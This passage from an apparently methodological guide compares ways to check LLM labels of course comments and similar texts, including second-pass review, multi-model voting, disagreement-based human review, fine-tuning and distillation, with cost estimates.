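Suppose the first call gives the comment "We were put in groups but hardly anyone talked to each other" the label "Students worked together", because the student mentions talking in groups. The second prompt could read:

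> Another model gave this comment the label "Students worked together". Strike the label out if the comment only mentions group work, or if it reports that students did not work together. Keep the label if any part of the comment reports that they did. Answer "keep" or "strike out".

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, tested this method on about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source software, discussed whether new projects had succeeded. GPT-4o checked each email for six criteria, such as whether the writer judged a project by its mentors' involvement. It did well on a first test set, with F-scores of 74 to 100. One researcher then read 60 emails that the model had labelled positive for each criterion, and found that 8 to 53 per cent of these labels were wrong, depending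 on the criterion.

The wrong labels fell into two classes. In a misinterpretation, the model did not follow the code's definition, often by ignoring an exclusion. In a meta-discussion, the email's writer debated whether a criterion mattered or what it meant, but did not apply it to the project. The second class resembles confusing topic with stance, since a question like "Should group work count towards the grade?" is about cooperation but does not report any.

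The researchers described both types of error in the second prompt and used it on the four criteria with the most wrong labels. The same version of GPT-4o did the second reading. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Criterion | Wrong labels among 60 | Wrong labels struck out | Right labels struck out | Share of labels that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
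| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 | 47% → 81% |
| Technical and market appeal | 28 | 21 | 2 | 53% → 81% |
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 | 73% → 91% |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 | 80% → 91% |

The last column shows the precision of the labels, which rose for all four criteria. Recall fell for three of them, and for mentor engagement the second reading removed a quarter of the right labels. The gain in precision still outweighed the loss in recall on 150 randomly chosen emails, where the F-score rose from 55 to 79 for mentor engagement, from 52 to 69 for technical and market appeal, and by 4 or 5 points for the other two. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers wrote the second prompt after studying the audited emails, then used the same emails to test it and to estimate the F-scores.

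The second reading was also too strict at first. GPT-4o tended to remove a label when one of the reasons for it was wrong, even if another reason was sound. The researchers told it twice in the prompt to keep such labels, the second time under a warning in capitals, but it still sometimes removed them. The same mistake could happen with a comment that both praises and criticises the group work.

Checking only the assigned labels saves money when they are rare. In this study, the second call processed only 15 per cent of the cases. But it skips comments that the first call left without the label, so it can't add a label that the first call missed.

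For stance reversals, it therefore matters which label the second call checks. In the earlier example with 1,000 comments, the model labelled 156 as criticism and 844 as praise, and the 844 included 60 complaints. Checking only the rarer label, criticism, would miss all 60. Suppose instead that the second call checks the praise labels, catches 75 per cent of the complaints and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real praise. It then rejects 84 labels, 45 on complaints and 39 on real praise. If the software relabels all 84 as criticism, the reversal rate of criticism falls from 30 to 7.5 per cent, but the reported share of criticism becomes 24 per cent instead of the true 20. Having a person read the 84 comments would avoid this overestimate.

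### Why a second reading can repeat the first

Dunivin and colleagues used the same model for the second call, so any improvement had to come from the new question and the list of known errors. A second prompt containing only "Is this label correct?" adds little information. If the model labeled "Great teamwork, I only had to write all of it myself" as praise the first time, it may well do so again.

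Repeating the same request doesn't help much either. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) recommend repeated runs to measure how much a model's answers vary, but point out that a perfectly stable measure can still be systematically biased.

Using a different model for the second reading is of limited help, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

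*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared second readings by the same model and by a different one, using 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Finding planted errors in documents is also quite different from judging a label on a short comment.

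### Combining several models

Majority voting works well only when models make different mistakes. If three models each reverse the stance of 10 per cent of complaints and their errors are independent, at least two of them reverse the same complaint in 2.8 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three misread the same complaints, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

In one recent study, voting did worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about law. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best model 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model answered correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

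*Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction* (Bombino, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective combination. Models had to decide whether an online comment praised the person it addressed (298 comments) or attacked them (340). The best single model, GPT-5.4-mini, made 36 errors on praise and 54 on attacks.

To detect attacks, the researchers ran three models in sequence. If GPT-4o labeled a comment "no attack", that label was final. If it labeled the comment an attack, the small open model Qwen2.5 7B classified it too. When Qwen also labeled it an attack, that label was final, and otherwise the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini's label. The sequence made 49 errors, five fewer than GPT-5.4-mini alone, because it missed fewer attacks while producing the same number of false alarms. The researchers chose the models and their order using the correct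 labels, which a real project could not do, and they doubt that such a small gain justifies the extra complexity.

The same strategy did not help with praise, possibly because many of those errors were on comments that people also found unclear. Seven people had labelled each comment for praise, and 17 of GPT-5.4-mini's 36 errors were on comments where they had split four to three. The reference labels for such comments are nearly random, so another model can't determine which label is right.

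Combining models may be more useful for estimating totals. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of model could reverse the direction of a relationship in a later statistical analysis. Correcting this with a human-labelled sample makes the estimates less precise, but in their tests, a combination of open-weight models recovered much of the lost precision.

### Using disagreement to choose what people read

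A project can also have a person read the comments on which the models disagree. Disagreement may be a better sign of error than a model's own confidence, which was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones in some of the studies above.

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested this on 1,260 public comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule. The rule set out which foods shops must stock if they accept food aid benefits. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and gave its main argument. When the models had to choose the argument from a fixed list of 17, the comments fell into four groups:

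| How the four models compared | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same argument | 377 | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 617 | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 156 | 12.4% |
| Different stances | 110 | 8.7% |

Checked against a person's labels for 150 comments, the models identified the stance correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the argument only 41 to 70 per cent. Here the stance was easier than the topic, the opposite of the pattern in stance reversal. This is probably because the target was a single named rule and people write to an agency to say whether they want it, whereas course comments rarely state a position so directly.

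Few enough comments receive different stances in the two readings that a person can read them all. Disagreement about the argument is much less selective and would send a person more than 60 per cent of the comments.

However, this method never shows a person the comments that all the models misread in the same way. There were roughly 3 or 4 of these in every 100 comments. The four models' error rates for stance add up to about 31 wrong labels per 100 comments. If an average of two models were wrong on each of the 8.7 comments per 100 where their stances differed, those comments account for about 17 wrong labels. The other 14 would then come from comments that all four models misread, with four wrong labels each. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 150 comments, but it shows why a reviewer should also read a random sample of the comments on which the models agree.

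Reviewers should probably label a comment before they see the models' answers. In a smaller test, one person labelled the main argument of each of 40 comments alone and then saw the models' labels. The person changed 21 of the 40 labels, and 12 of the new labels matched one that a model had proposed. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but they made the human labels less independent of the models'.

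### Training on labelled examples

Developers usually build a trained classifier by fine-tuning a small model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, on comments that people have already labelled. The classifier returns a category number, so the wording of the labels can't mislead it as it can a prompted model. But it learns any pattern that separates the categories in its training examples, including shortcuts, as BanglaBERT probably did with political vocabulary.

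Three studies compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones on quite different tasks. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims, such as that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. Each comment expressed belief in the claim, corrected it or did neither, which is close to for, against and neither. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) sorted German survey answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories. Weng and colleagues studied negation in radiology reports. The table gives F-scores.

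| Study | Labelled examples for training | Fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 240 per claim | RoBERTa, 62 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 50 |
| von der Heyde and colleagues | 4,048 | GPT-4o, 87 | GPT-4o with 22 examples, 71 |
| Weng and colleagues | 4,200 | BERT, 98.5 | GPT-5.3 Chat with 10 examples, 97.4 |

In the Reddit study, most of RoBERTa's lead came from comments that expressed belief in a claim. Its F-score for these was 52, compared with 34 for Haiku and 17 for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who correct a claim often cite evidence or write "actually", whereas people who believe one tend to show it indirectly, through outrage or jokes. RoBERTa also scored far lower on belief than on corrections, where its F-score was 71, so training reduced the difference between the two but did not eliminate it.

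The prompts, though, never stated the claim. They listed three labels, "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary", and showed the comment, so the language models had to judge its stance without being told the target. The annotators had guidelines for each claim, and those for the water claim counted public outrage and anger at billionaires as belief. RoBERTa could learn that convention from examples, but the prompted models could not have guessed it.

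When the researchers used more specific labels for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse", Sonnet's average F-scores for the three claims rose to 65, 52 and 54. RoBERTa reached 69, 62 and 56. Most of RoBERTa's lead over the best prompted model disappeared on two of the three claims. The researchers did not test prompts with worked examples.

In the German survey, fine-tuning helped most with the categories "no reason" and "other". The human coders put answers such as "???" under "no reason", but the prompted GPT-4o often returned no category for them. It already did very well on the most common reasons, such as the payment or interest in the topic. Fine-tuning thus mainly taught the model the coders' conventions for leftover answers. None of the categories stated a stance, so the study provides little evidence about reversals. An older classifier trained on about 5,000 answers also beat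 the prompted GPT-4o, with a median F-score of 83 compared with 72.

In the radiology study, Weng and colleagues trained models on 28 different amounts of data, from 42 to 4,200 reports. With 840 reports or fewer, the trained models were on average no better than the prompted ones. With 1,260 or more, they beat all three prompted models, but their average lead over GPT-5.3 Chat was less than one point.

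### Training a small model on a large model's labels

In distillation, a large model labels the training examples and a small model learns from them. Weng and colleagues found that, with up to 840 reports, classifiers trained on the large models' labels scored about 4 points lower than those trained on human labels. With more reports, the gap was about 2 points. GPT-5.3 Chat was the most accurate of the three large models, but its labels did not produce significantly better classifiers than labels from the cheaper Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

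Distillation can pass on the large model's mistakes. The researchers looked at 29 cases that a classifier trained on human labels got right and one trained on GPT-5.3's labels got wrong. GPT-5.3 had made the same error in 13 of them and was right in the other 16, so those 16 errors came from the small model.

Recognition fell most for compact forms of negation. Radiologists sometimes write "(–) Metastasis" to mean there is none. BERT recognised 97 per cent of such cases after training on human labels, but only 66 per cent after training on GPT-5.3's. Much of this loss did not show in the overall F-score, because 84 per cent of the negations in the reports were ordinary ones such as "no evidence of". A classifier trained on a language model's labels for course comments could similarly do well on "not" but miss "hardly" or sarcasm, so a project should test it on minimal pairs as well as on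 a random sample.

### When each method is worth its cost

Training a classifier is rarely worthwhile for a few hundred course comments, because the university would have to label most of them first and could then just use those labels. Labeling the comments with one good prompted model and checking the praise with a second call costs a few dollars at most. Having a person read the comments whose labels the second call removed adds an hour or two of work.

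A second reading is most useful when a check of the first labels shows many errors of a few recurring kinds. Dunivin and colleagues didn't use it on the two criteria with the lowest error rates, 8 and 12 per cent, because there was little to gain.

Running several models multiplies the cost of classifying each comment. The extra cost makes much more sense if the project has people to read the comments the models disagree on than if it only wants a majority vote.

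Trained classifiers are cheap to run, but labelling their training data is expensive. In the radiology study, a small model processed 1,200 reports in 57 seconds for about one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80. If a person earning $20 an hour labels 1,000 comments at one minute each, the labels cost about $333. The same money would pay for prompting GPT-5.3 to label about 18,500 texts at 1.8 cents each, or Haiku to label about 250,000 at the roughly 0.13 cents per comment that Lee and colleagues paid. Price alone therefore justifies training only for large collections, or for surveys that a university repeats for many years with the same codebook.

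Distillation lowers the cost of labels. Weng and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 63 to 126 hours to label 4,200 reports, whereas labeling them with GPT-5.3 Chat cost about $76 and required 6 to 12 hours of an expert's time to write the prompt. A project still needs human labels to test the classifier, but a few hundred may be enough.

Training a classifier takes more labelling when complaints are rare. Lee and colleagues had 80 training comments per class for each claim, because they had used GPT-4o to find candidates and then balanced the classes. To find 80 complaints in a random sample, a person has to label about 400 comments if 20 per cent are complaints, and about 4,000 if only 2 per cent are. Searching with a prompted model is quicker, but it will tend to find complaints that such a model already recognises, so the classifier gets few examples of those whose stance the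 model reverses.

A classifier on the university's own computers also doesn't change unless someone retrains it, so its measured error rates stay valid for longer than a commercial model's. The error rates still need checking when the survey question or the way students write changes.
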